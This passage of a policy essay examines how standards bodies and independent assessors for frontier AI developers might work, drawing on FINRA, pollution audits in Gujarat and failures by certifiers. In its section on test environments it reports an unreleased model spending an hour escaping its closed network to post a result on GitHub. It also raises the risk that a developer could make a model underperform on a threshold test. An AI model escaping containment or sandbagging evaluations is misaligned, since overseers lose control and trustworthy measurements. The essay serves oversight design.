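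**The Frontier Model Forum** is a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In April 2026 the first three were using it to share information about Chinese competitors copying their models' abilities, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Rivals will evidently exchange sensitive information when they all stand to gain, so they could probably exchange warnings about failed safeguards too. But the Forum doesn't inspect its members and depends on what they choose to tell it.

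| Candidate | Who decides | Speed | View inside developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, by consensus | About three years per standard | Only what committee members bring |
| European committees | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Missed a two-year deadline | Only what committee members bring |
| CAISI and the AI Security Institute | Governments | Days to weeks per test, but no binding standards | Some unreleased models, by agreement |
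| International network | Its member institutes | Slower than a single institute, since members must agree on methods | None of its own |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | As fast as members can agree | What members choose to share |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Undecided | New tests perhaps every quarter | Undecided |

### Hassabis's proposal

The last candidate in the table grew out of an essay. On 14 July 2026 the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed an American standards body that would work roughly like this:

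1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "frontier-class", and its developer as a "frontier lab".
2. The developer shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test whether the model could help with hacking or biological weapons, and whether it deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards.
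4. The body revises the tests, perhaps every quarter, and drops those that have become too easy. Eventually it writes secret tests of its own so that developers can't train their models to pass them.
5. Once the process has proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass before anyone can deploy it in the American market.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. Frontier labs would also adopt good practices, such as vetting key staff and publishing technical details of their models. Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body running within months, ideally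 before the end of the year.

The proposal is much stronger on testing models than on inspecting companies, so the body could miss what a developer does with its models internally. If a test score decides who counts as a frontier lab, a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny would also have a reason to make its model do badly on that test. Hassabis, however, expects the title to be prestigious enough that companies will want it.

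According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei's rival plan would create a government agency modeled on the aviation regulator, with the power from its first day to block releases.

### How the brokers' regulator works

Hassabis took his model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses individuals, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Its members' fees fund it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it and must approve most of its rules.

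FINRA can fine or expel a broker, and a firm that deals in securities with the public generally has to belong, so FINRA is much more powerful than a typical standards committee. Its critics say it doesn't use that power enough. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, said some large brokers found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to follow the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities disputes and whose clients may benefit from making FINRA look lax, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

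Brokers are also an awkward comparison because there are far more of them than AI developers. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can lose one with little effect on its budget. If six developers paid equal shares for an AI standards body, each would provide about 17% of its budget, and in a voluntary scheme any of them could leave. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, suggest binding developers to several years of both funding and access to their models, including internal ones, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw its money or its models. They would also have companies pay for shared testing equipment and neutral funders pay for the standards, so that no industry money goes to the people who define "safe".

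### The federal version stalls

At first the government seemed interested. Within days of Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The SEC would oversee the new body. According to Kahn, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulator, but this overlooks the commodities regulator, which oversees one for the futures industry. Neither agency has obvious authority over AI models, so making the tests compulsory would presumably take a new law.

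The plan then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a fuller account in Chinese, links the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more. Both accounts rely on the same article in The Information, a technology news site, so they don't confirm each other, and that article cited unnamed people.

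### What SAFA would do

The three companies had been discussing a shared body even before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. By late September they had a provisional name for it, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. 李 lists its intended functions:

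- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out what developers must do to keep the safety promises they have already made
- certifying auditors and audit organisations
- choosing the benchmarks that decide which models need assessment.

The incident rules may be the most valuable of these. If every developer reported incidents in the same form, SAFA could see which failures were common, as Hartford did with its boilers. The third function is also useful, because when a developer promises "strong security" in its safety framework, an auditor can't check the promise until somebody has decided what counts as strong.

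Much about SAFA is still undecided. The working group hadn't agreed whether SAFA should test models itself or leave that to CAISI, which some members thought had too few resources. It also hadn't decided who could join, and Stan notes that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers. With neither compulsory membership nor a government agency to approve its rules, SAFA would lack the two features that most distinguish FINRA from a trade association.

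Its leadership was also undecided. Candidates for the top jobs included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran science policy in the Biden White House, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 says only that they hadn't formally approached some of the people on the list. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR. She knows more about developers than almost anyone outside them, but she would be advising a body that might decide whether METR qualified as an auditor.

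Press reports in early October disagreed about whether SAFA had already started. The companies' own statements suggest it was still only planned. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). None of the three appears to have announced a launch since then. In November OpenAI still said that no standards existed for outsiders who evaluate a company from within, which suggests that its own standards body was not yet operating.

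AI companies may set their own standards before ISO does. The White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, says they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", as quoted in Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. They later agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. That would be four months after the signing, far faster than ISO. But the White House didn't make clear whether the companies would share one set of standards or each write their own, and an inspector would find it hard to compare companies with six different sets.

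### From an incident to a standard

Isolating test environments would be a good subject for a first AI standard. Developers test whether a model can hack by giving it practice targets inside a network that has to stay closed. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed incidents in tests of their models, in addition to OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face. In another case at OpenAI, an unreleased model had conflicting instructions about where to post a result. It spent an hour getting out of its closed environment to post the result on GitHub, a website for sharing code, Kahn reports. Because several competitors had trouble with the same kind of work, an inspector should suspect that a practice they share is the cause.

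The following case is an illustration of how the five-step cycle might deal with this. The companies, the inspectors and their findings are fictional.

1. **Inspection.** An inspector visits a developer that has forty closed test environments. The engineers show her the setting that cuts each one off from the internet. She asks to see it work, and has a harmless program in each environment try to send a message to a computer she controls.
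2. **Weakness.** Two of the forty messages arrive. Months earlier an engineer had opened a connection to install some software, and a colleague later copied his settings into a new environment.
3. **Remedy.** The engineers can't just ban connections, because their tests need new software every week. They agree with the inspector to keep an approved copy of the software inside the closed network, and to run her harmless program automatically before every test. If a message gets out, the test doesn't start. Over two months the check stops three tests, one of them by mistake.
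4. **Standard.** A committee considers the remedy. Two large developers want to require separate computers for every test. A smaller one rents its computers and couldn't comply. The committee decides to specify the result, which is that no message gets out, and to let each company choose its equipment.
5. **Checks elsewhere.** At a second developer all the environments pass. But the inspector learns that the company also sends models to an outside testing firm, whose environments nobody has checked. The standard covers only developers' own premises, so the committee has to revise it.

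The finished standard might look like this:

| Requirement | How an inspector would check it |
|---|---|
| No connection to outside systems without a named person's approval | Try to send harmless messages out of a random sample of environments |
| Two separate barriers, which different teams set up | Switch off one barrier in an empty environment and see whether the other holds |
| An automatic check before every test | Search the logs for tests that started without one |
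| Practice targets that belong to the developer | Compare the list of targets with public records of who owns them |
| Monitoring of the whole task, and someone on duty who can stop it | Hold an unannounced drill and time the response |
| A prompt report of any escape to the standards body and anyone affected | Compare the reports with the monitoring logs |

The monitoring requirement reflects OpenAI's conclusion from its own incidents that steps can look innocent individually but add up to something harmful.

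The requirement for two teams may look fussy, but safety engineers have a simple formula that shows why it matters:

chance that both barriers fail ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

Here p is the chance that a given barrier fails, and β is the share of failures whose cause affects both barriers, such as a wrong setting copied from the first to the second. If each barrier fails in 1 test out of 100 and the barriers share no causes of failure, both fail in about 1 test out of 10,000. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, both fail in about 1 test out of 900. A second barrier therefore helps much less if the same person sets up both. The formula also assumes that failures happen by chance, but a capable model may search for them, so the real risk could be higher.

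### Is the science too young?

The most common objection to AI standards is that nobody knows enough to write them. Nguyen and colleagues, who include a former chief AI adviser at America's national standards institute, accept much of this. They say there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Tests become outdated as models improve, and testers often don't report how uncertain their results are.

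The objection is convincing for some standards. Suppose a committee barred developers from releasing any model that solves more than 20% of a set of hacking problems. A tester who gave the model better tools might raise its score from 15% to 30%, so whether the same model passed would depend on who tested it. A premature standard like this could do more harm than having none, because a developer that passed could tell customers and officials that its model was safe.

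But the objection hardly applies to the isolation standard. An inspector doesn't need to know anything about how the model thinks to find out whether messages leave a closed network. The same goes for whether a company kept its logs, tested a model before staff used it, or reported an incident on time.

Nguyen and colleagues prefer **standards for process**. They would certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring, and say openly that early evaluations of models are provisional. This is sensible as long as inspectors test what the procedures achieve. The inspector in the illustration would have learned nothing from reading the network settings, which were correct on paper.

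Hassabis proposes frequent revision. Quarterly updates would allow twelve revisions in the three years that ISO has typically needed to write a standard. But constant change makes results hard to compare. If a developer's model fails 10% of the spring tests and 5% of the summer ones, its safeguards may have improved or the tests may have become easier. The standards body could reuse some questions each quarter to allow comparison, but developers would then have longer to train their models on them. Companies also need time to meet requirements that involve new equipment or staff. The best approach is probably to keep the main requirements stable for a few years and put the tests in an annex that changes every quarter.

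**A standing audit board** would start without detailed rules. A developer or an inspector would bring it a case, such as whether a new model's safeguards were good enough for staff to start using the model. A panel of experts would hear the evidence, decide, and publish its reasons. Later panels would follow earlier decisions unless they had grounds not to. Once a dozen cases had come out the same way, a committee could turn them into a standard.

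Hospital ethics boards judge each proposed experiment on patients against broad principles, because no rulebook could anticipate every experiment. American accountants created a task force in 1984 to settle new questions faster than their main standards board could. These precedents suggest case-by-case judgement can work in a changing field, but ethics boards have a reputation for reaching different decisions about the same study.

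An AI board would need a lot of expert time. If six developers each brought it one major decision a month, it would hear 72 cases a year. At three days each, those would take 216 working days, almost a full-time job for every member. The board would also face the disputes over redaction, since a decision without its reasons is useless as a precedent. It would be more practical for the board to hear only the hardest cases and leave the rest to inspectors with written standards.

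The science is still young, which is a good reason to delay standards for how dangerous a model is allowed to be, but not standards for how developers handle models.

### Would the largest developers write the rules against their rivals?

In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them" and whose interests they protect.

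Gomez has an interest of his own, since Cohere competes with these companies. Still, his later conduct fits what he said. In November Cohere signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. The signatories promised to allow some independent testing and to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, which had proposed the American standards body, didn't sign. Cohere seems willing to accept shared standards when it takes part in setting them.

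Standards can hurt smaller competitors by adding costs. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more. One million dollars is 5% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 million a year and 0.005% for one that earns $20 billion. A standard can also require something that only one type of company can do. Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can run a copy on their own computer. The developers can't monitor how people use those copies or withdraw them if someone finds a flaw. A rule requiring every developer to monitor all use of its models would in effect ban open models.

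Such a ban might be justified for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. But closed developers stand to profit from a ban, so they shouldn't decide whether it's justified.

Hassabis's proposal would exempt start-ups and academics whose models fall below the threshold, let any company qualify as a frontier lab, and give open-source developers seats on the board. Under the plans for SAFA, Meta and many open-model developers would stay outside the first round of assessments. That spares them the cost for now, but it could also leave them with no say in rules that later apply to them. Those rules may apply to them before long. In July, Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open models, released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

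According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, without coordination across the industry. Yet Meta signed the White House Accord, which commits it to meeting regularly with its competitors about standards.

A fair rule can still harm a company if a competitor gets to interpret it. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. A smaller company, Hydrolevel, had just won an important customer with a different design. A McDonnell & Miller executive sat on the committee responsible for the part of ASME's boiler code that covered these devices. He helped write a letter asking whether designs like Hydrolevel's met the code, and the committee's chairman, who had also worked on the letter, drafted the reply. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply to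 persuade customers that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to conspire against a rival.

An AI audit board would be especially open to this kind of abuse, because its only job would be to interpret. Its members would have to stand aside from any case that involved their employer's competitors. There are so few frontier developers that this would rule out almost everyone who worked for one.

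Developers also worry about antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes real concern at these companies that working with competitors on safety could bring investigations, and Lawfare quotes Anthropic asking for clarity about how far developers can collaborate on standards. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, has urged the antitrust agencies to say clearly that coordination on standards and safety testing often helps competition.

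The antitrust risk depends greatly on what the companies agree to do. American courts usually weigh a technical standard's benefits against any harm to competition, but they are far harsher when competitors agree to produce less. Amodei wants developers to coordinate on the pace of progress, and has said this would need a narrow waiver from the government. Someone has sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, claiming that they agreed to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law with the Justice Department, has expressed doubts about waivers.

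The Center for AI Safety suggests that the Accord's clause about regular meetings might in practice serve as the waiver Amodei wanted. It would be a weak waiver, because the Accord isn't a law and a promise by federal officials not to sue wouldn't stop a state or a private company from suing. Only Congress could reliably protect the companies from all of these lawsuits.

In 2004, Congress gave standards bodies some protection in antitrust lawsuits. A body that has notified the antitrust agencies of its work pays only actual damages if it loses, rather than the usual triple damages. To qualify, it has to be open to the interests its standards affect, balance those interests, decide by consensus and allow appeals. The law does not protect the companies that take part in the body. SAFA might qualify if it let Cohere, Meta and open-model developers help write its standards, as its critics are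 asking.

Hassabis also suggested that his standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. SAFA would face less legal risk without that function. If the same people met to write a standard for test environments and to agree on how fast to release models, a court might treat the standards work as a cover for the agreement. A slowdown may be a good idea, but a government would have to order it or Congress would have to permit it.

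## Can inspectors who help developers stay independent?

In the inspection cycle, the people who advise a company may later have to judge whether their own advice worked. At the laundry, the inspector helped the engineer choose a hand lever for the sticking valve, and six months later the valve passed its test. If it had stuck again, she would have had to tell a client who might blame her that her own remedy had failed. It would have been easier to conclude that the engineer hadn't pulled the lever often enough. The conflict gets worse once a committee makes the lever a standard, because an inspector who finds fault with levers is then criticising a rule that her own organisation proposed.

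Refusing to advise has drawbacks too. The inspector worked on the remedy with the engineer and so learned why nobody would test the valve monthly. Norway's offshore regulator avoids the conflict between advising and inspecting by never endorsing solutions, and a Norwegian platform repeated an old failure. INPO accepts the conflict and both helps and rates nuclear plants, while a government agency inspects the same plants. In AI, an assessor who has just defeated a developer's monitoring system may know more than anyone about how to repair it, so a rule that kept her from sharing that knowledge would be a serious loss.

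### What the strictest class of inspector may not do

The international standard for inspection bodies, ISO/IEC 17020, sorts them by how independent they are. The current edition came out on 27 March 2026, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a notice from UKAS, Britain's accreditation body. Inspection bodies accredited under the 2012 edition have three years to switch.

The old edition had three classes. Type A bodies were fully independent, and Type B bodies were in-house and served only their own company. *LF 56 Inspection*, a checklist from the accreditor PJLA, explains that Type C bodies belonged to an organisation that designed, made, used or repaired the things they inspected, but could also work for outsiders. The new edition keeps Type A and replaces the other two with "Type non-A", which ISO (2026) says reduces ambiguity.

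NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), from Australia's accreditation body, sets out the rules for Type A inspection bodies. An inspection body of this type and its staff may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the thing they inspect, or anything similar that competes with it. The inspection body can't be part of a company that does any of this. It also can't share owners, directors, managers or contracts with such a company if the link could influence an inspection.

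In NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020 Standard Application Document* (2026), influence includes the power to affect which inspectors go to a particular customer, what they earn, or how they work on a particular job. Safeguards can't make up for breaking the main Type A rules, at least under the old edition of the standard. ILAC's *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020), guidance from the accreditors' global association, treated compliance as a yes-or-no matter, so a body that broke one of these rules had to end the situation or give up the Type A label.

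A non-A body can both repair and inspect, but it has to keep the two jobs separate. The same person can't do both on the same item unless the rules of the inspection scheme explicitly allow it and the results don't suffer. Where one person does both, NATA requires the client to know and agree, and suggests precautions such as taking photographs and keeping the replaced parts. These precautions partly address the opposite bias, which is that an inspector who earns money from repairs may find too many faults. An AI assessor that also sold monitoring software would have the same incentive.

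On a strict reading, if the laundry inspector had designed the lever, she could no longer inspect that boiler as a Type A inspector. She might also be unable to inspect other boilers with similar levers. Likewise, a body that helped design OpenAI's monitoring might no longer qualify as a Type A inspector of Anthropic's. It could presumably still tell a developer exactly what was wrong, as long as the developer designed the repair.

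But the Type A rules don't stop a company from choosing and paying its own inspector. ISO/IEC require inspection bodies of both types to resist financial pressure and not to pay staff in ways that influence the results. An inspection body can follow both rules and still know that it may lose a client if it writes a harsh report.

### Auditors by lottery in Gujarat

An experiment in India measured how much that knowledge matters. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution, recommended improvements, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its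 certificate for filing a false report.

Plants nevertheless paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile factory. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the terms. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years:

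1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges measured a random fifth of the readings again on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

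Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract the regulator's attention. Under the new system, the share of readings falsely reported as within the limit was 23 percentage points lower, a drop of about 80%.

If an auditor took one reading at each of 100 plants, 29 plants would get a false pass under the old system and about six would under the new one. Real plants have several readings each, so the share of plants with at least one false pass could be higher than these figures.

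Average pollution at the plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the readings vary. If pollution followed a bell curve, a plant that ranked 50th cleanest out of 100 would move up to about 42nd. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. More honest audits seem to have reduced pollution partly because the regulator was ready to act on them.

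Differences in honesty between auditors don't fully explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held up when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems. False reports fell sharply even though auditors recommended improvements to plants under both systems, which suggests that choosing and paying one's own auditor can do more damage than receiving advice from it. But an auditor who recommends a better filter is less committed to it than one who designs the filter and judges it a year later.

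The researchers tested the four changes together, so they couldn't separate the effect of each, although they found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also argue that each change depends on the others. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and with checks alone, plants would still prefer lenient auditors. AI assessors' work is also harder to check, because two competent teams might reasonably disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer, whereas two teams measuring the same chimney can expect similar numbers.

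### Implants and a dam

Two large German certifiers, both descended from the old boiler associations, show how the trouble looks from the inside.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP's quality system, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before the visits. TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, by which time hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants.

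A German patient sued, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was using the wrong gel. In 2017 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, though it had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. French courts contradicted one another for years, until a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too. PIP's founder received a four-year prison sentence for fraud.

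TÜV Rheinland wasn't judging its own advice, so keeping advisers away from the inspection wouldn't have revealed which gel PIP was using. Someone needed to compare how much medical gel PIP had bought with how many implants it had sold, much as an AI inspector might compare a developer's chips with its recorded training runs. European law now requires certifiers to visit makers of such devices unannounced at least once every five years.

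**TÜV SÜD** had a closer relationship with its client. On 25 January 2019 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil, killing 270 people. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had declared the dam stable the previous year, while also doing consulting work for the owner, the mining company Vale. Engineers judge such a dam partly by its safety factor:

safety factor = strength resisting a collapse ÷ forces pushing towards one

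In May 2018 a TÜV SÜD engineer warned colleagues by email that the dam would probably fall short of the minimum safety factor of 1.3. He wrote that, strictly speaking, they couldn't sign the stability declaration, and that the mine would have to stop work without it. TÜV SÜD signed the declaration even though the calculated factor was only 1.09.

State prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide in 2020, five of them from TÜV SÜD. The prosecutors alleged that Vale had rewarded cooperative consultants and replaced others who wouldn't approve the dam. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse. Whatever the courts decide about individuals, the email shows that the engineers had the number they needed and knew how refusing to sign would hurt their client, so better access wouldn't have helped them.

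### Who chooses and pays AI's assessors?

AI developers choose their own assessors, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. Reuters reported in October 2026 that experts were concerned about this, at a time when no law or agreed standards limited the choice. The developers also supply much of what assessors work with. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, and OpenAI promised Apollo Research the computing power it needs for its tests.

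A developer can sometimes properly supply equipment for its own inspection. ISO/IEC standards allow an inspector to borrow equipment from the manufacturer if the inspector takes responsibility for whether it works. An assessor could therefore use a developer's computers, but check that they give correct results and that the developer doesn't restrict computing power when the tests become inconvenient for it.

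Three of the assessors have very different interests:

| Assessor | Where its money comes from | Its work for the developer | What might sway it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations; it takes no fees from developers for assessments | Assesses Anthropic and OpenAI | Fear of losing access |
| Goodfire | Investors and customers | Helps OpenAI's researchers understand and debug models in training | Its findings serve the people whose work it studies |
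| Faculty | Clients' fees; Accenture owns it | Embedded evaluator at Anthropic | Its parent company's other business with Anthropic |

**Goodfire** is closer to an adviser than an inspector because it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, which needn't be a criticism, since a developer that wants to understand its models should hire people who can help. But if Goodfire helps repair a training run, somebody else should judge whether the run is safe.

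Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. This is some evidence that Goodfire's founders want to stay independent. It also shows that a developer can offer an assessor billions of dollars by proposing to buy it, even without paying it a fee.

**Faculty** is a commercial firm whose parent, Accenture, announced a partnership in December 2025 with Anthropic, the company Faculty assesses, to bring Claude to Accenture's business clients. A harsh report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's. Under the Type A rules, Faculty's status would depend on whether Accenture could influence its findings, for instance by deciding its evaluators' pay. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical. Nothing suggests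 that Accenture has interfered, but people outside the company have no way to check.

Taken literally, the Type A ban on inspectors using what they inspect would also disqualify METR, because its staff analyse data with Claude. An AI version of the rule would have to distinguish assessors that use a model as a tool from those whose owners make money selling it.

Charities have donors with interests of their own. Miles Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits. It has taken money from current and former employees of frontier developers and from an AI insurance company (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The insurer writes standards that auditors could use, so it has a commercial reason to want more audits. AVERI doesn't carry out audits itself, so the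 rules it recommends wouldn't bring it clients.

### Does refusing the fee solve the problem?

Refusing payment removes an assessor's most obvious reason to please a developer, but the assessor still depends on the developer for access. Without access, it has little to report and soon little to offer its donors. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

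In one respect, METR depends more on each developer than Gujarat's auditors did on each plant. An audit team with 15 plants could lose one and keep 93% of its work. If METR lost one of the four developers in its 2026 pilot, it would keep only 75% of them, and the one it lost might be the one with the most dangerous model.

But METR has protections that the auditors in Gujarat lacked. A factory could quietly replace an auditor, whereas journalists would notice if Anthropic removed METR. METR's donors also presumably want it to find problems, so a reputation for leniency would hurt it. METR has already published verdicts that embarrassed Anthropic.

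The bias is therefore probably weaker than in Gujarat, and more likely to affect what an assessor leaves out than what it says. METR and Redwood admitted that worry about deterring developers had influenced their report on the Hugging Face break-in. Refusing fees can't remove that worry; removing it would require a right of access that a developer couldn't withdraw.

### What the remedies would cost

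Rotation and certification are the most familiar remedies, and Gujarat had both when auditors were falsely passing 29% of readings. Rotation stops an assessor from becoming too friendly with one company, but an assessor looking for its next client still gains from a reputation for leniency. In AI, rotation would also discard what assessors have learned. METR spent part of its eleven weeks at Anthropic learning what to ask, and a new assessor would have to learn much of that again. Moving individual evaluators every few years, with some overlap, would lose less of this knowledge than replacing the whole organisation.

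**Pooled fees** address the money more directly. Koivula and Tlaie estimated that the common fund they proposed would raise $10 million to $50 million from each leading developer. AVERI's budget gives a rough idea of what that could buy. It wanted $13 million for 14 staff over two years:

cost per person per year = $13 million ÷ (14 × 2) ≈ $464,000

At that price, one developer's contribution would pay for about 20 to 110 people a year. Technical assessors may cost more than a think tank's staff, but the fund could still afford more than the six people Apollo is sending to OpenAI.

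The difficulty is deciding who controls the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, provide the initial money, and that an independent non-profit run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. If developers could appoint the non-profit's directors, they would still be choosing their assessors indirectly. The fund should also pay more for accurate work, as Gujarat did, to give assessors a reason to inspect thoroughly.

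**Random assignment** would stop developers from shopping for a lenient assessor. Gujarat could draw from dozens of audit firms, but only a handful of organisations have the skills to inspect AI developers, and they specialise in different things. A biosecurity team would be no use inspecting a training run, so the fund could hold a separate draw for each subject among the bodies qualified to assess it. Even a draw between two bodies would help, because neither could win more work by being lenient.

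The fund could also pay a second body to recheck a random part of each assessment. METR's study of Anthropic's progress took about 28 person-weeks, so repeating a fifth of it would take five to six more. That is little work compared with the value of learning how often competent assessors disagree, though the second body would need the same access as the first.

**Separate teams for advice and judgement** mean that nobody has to judge their own work, because one team helps repair a monitoring system and another tests the repair. But both teams may still want to keep the developer as a client. Koivula and Tlaie point to Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud.

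It would be safer for a different organisation to judge the repair. The adviser could write down beforehand what result would show that the repair had failed, which would make a failure harder to explain away. Bringing in a second organisation takes up more scarce experts, who have to learn why the first one chose that remedy. This may be worth doing only for the safeguards that matter most and for any remedy that is becoming a standard.

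**Hiring bans** would keep an evaluator from going easy on a developer that might hire her. Kahn notes that the companies under audit often hire away the few people qualified to audit them. American law makes accounting firms wait a year before auditing a company whose new finance chief came from their audit team. But a similar rule in AI would make it harder to recruit evaluators, many of whom might want to work for a developer one day. California, where several of these organisations are based, also voids most contracts that stop people from changing jobs, and competitors that agree not to hire certain workers risk an antitrust case, so a legislature would probably have to impose the ban.

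A less burdensome rule would require evaluators to disclose job offers and step aside while they are considering one. Evaluators who own shares need a stricter rule. As Koivula and Tlaie point out, an assessor who used to work for a developer may own shares that she can't yet sell. She shouldn't assess that company, and probably not its rivals either, since a damning report on a rival could raise the value of her shares.

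Accreditation can't guarantee honesty. Gujarat's auditors had certificates, and TÜV Rheinland had official approval to certify medical devices. But accreditation can ensure that somebody watches the inspectors. NATA, for example, requires inspection bodies to observe each inspector at work at least once every three years. For AI, an accreditor would first need to know what a competent inspection looks like, and there is no agreement on that yet.

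In the meantime, an accreditor could label each assessment by how independent it is. ISO/IEC let a body be Type A for one activity and non-A for another, so METR might qualify as Type A when it measures how fast research is moving and as non-A when it helps a developer strengthen its monitoring. A state register of auditors could record the same distinction. Readers of a report would then know whether its authors had helped build what they were judging.

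## What could make developers accept inspection and act on it?

A developer can ignore an inspector who is competent, independent and right. At Peach Bottom, INPO's warnings achieved little until a government agency closed the plant, and AI inspectors have less behind them than INPO had. Seven things could push a developer to admit inspectors or repair what they find. From weakest to strongest, they are roughly these:

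| Means | Who applies it | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | The press, staff, other companies | A public answer |
| White House Accord | Each company, to itself | Nothing by law |
| Customers | Large buyers, including governments | Inspection of what they buy, if they can do without it |
| Insurance | Insurers | Inspection and repairs, as a condition of cover |
| Liability | Courts | Payment after somebody is hurt |
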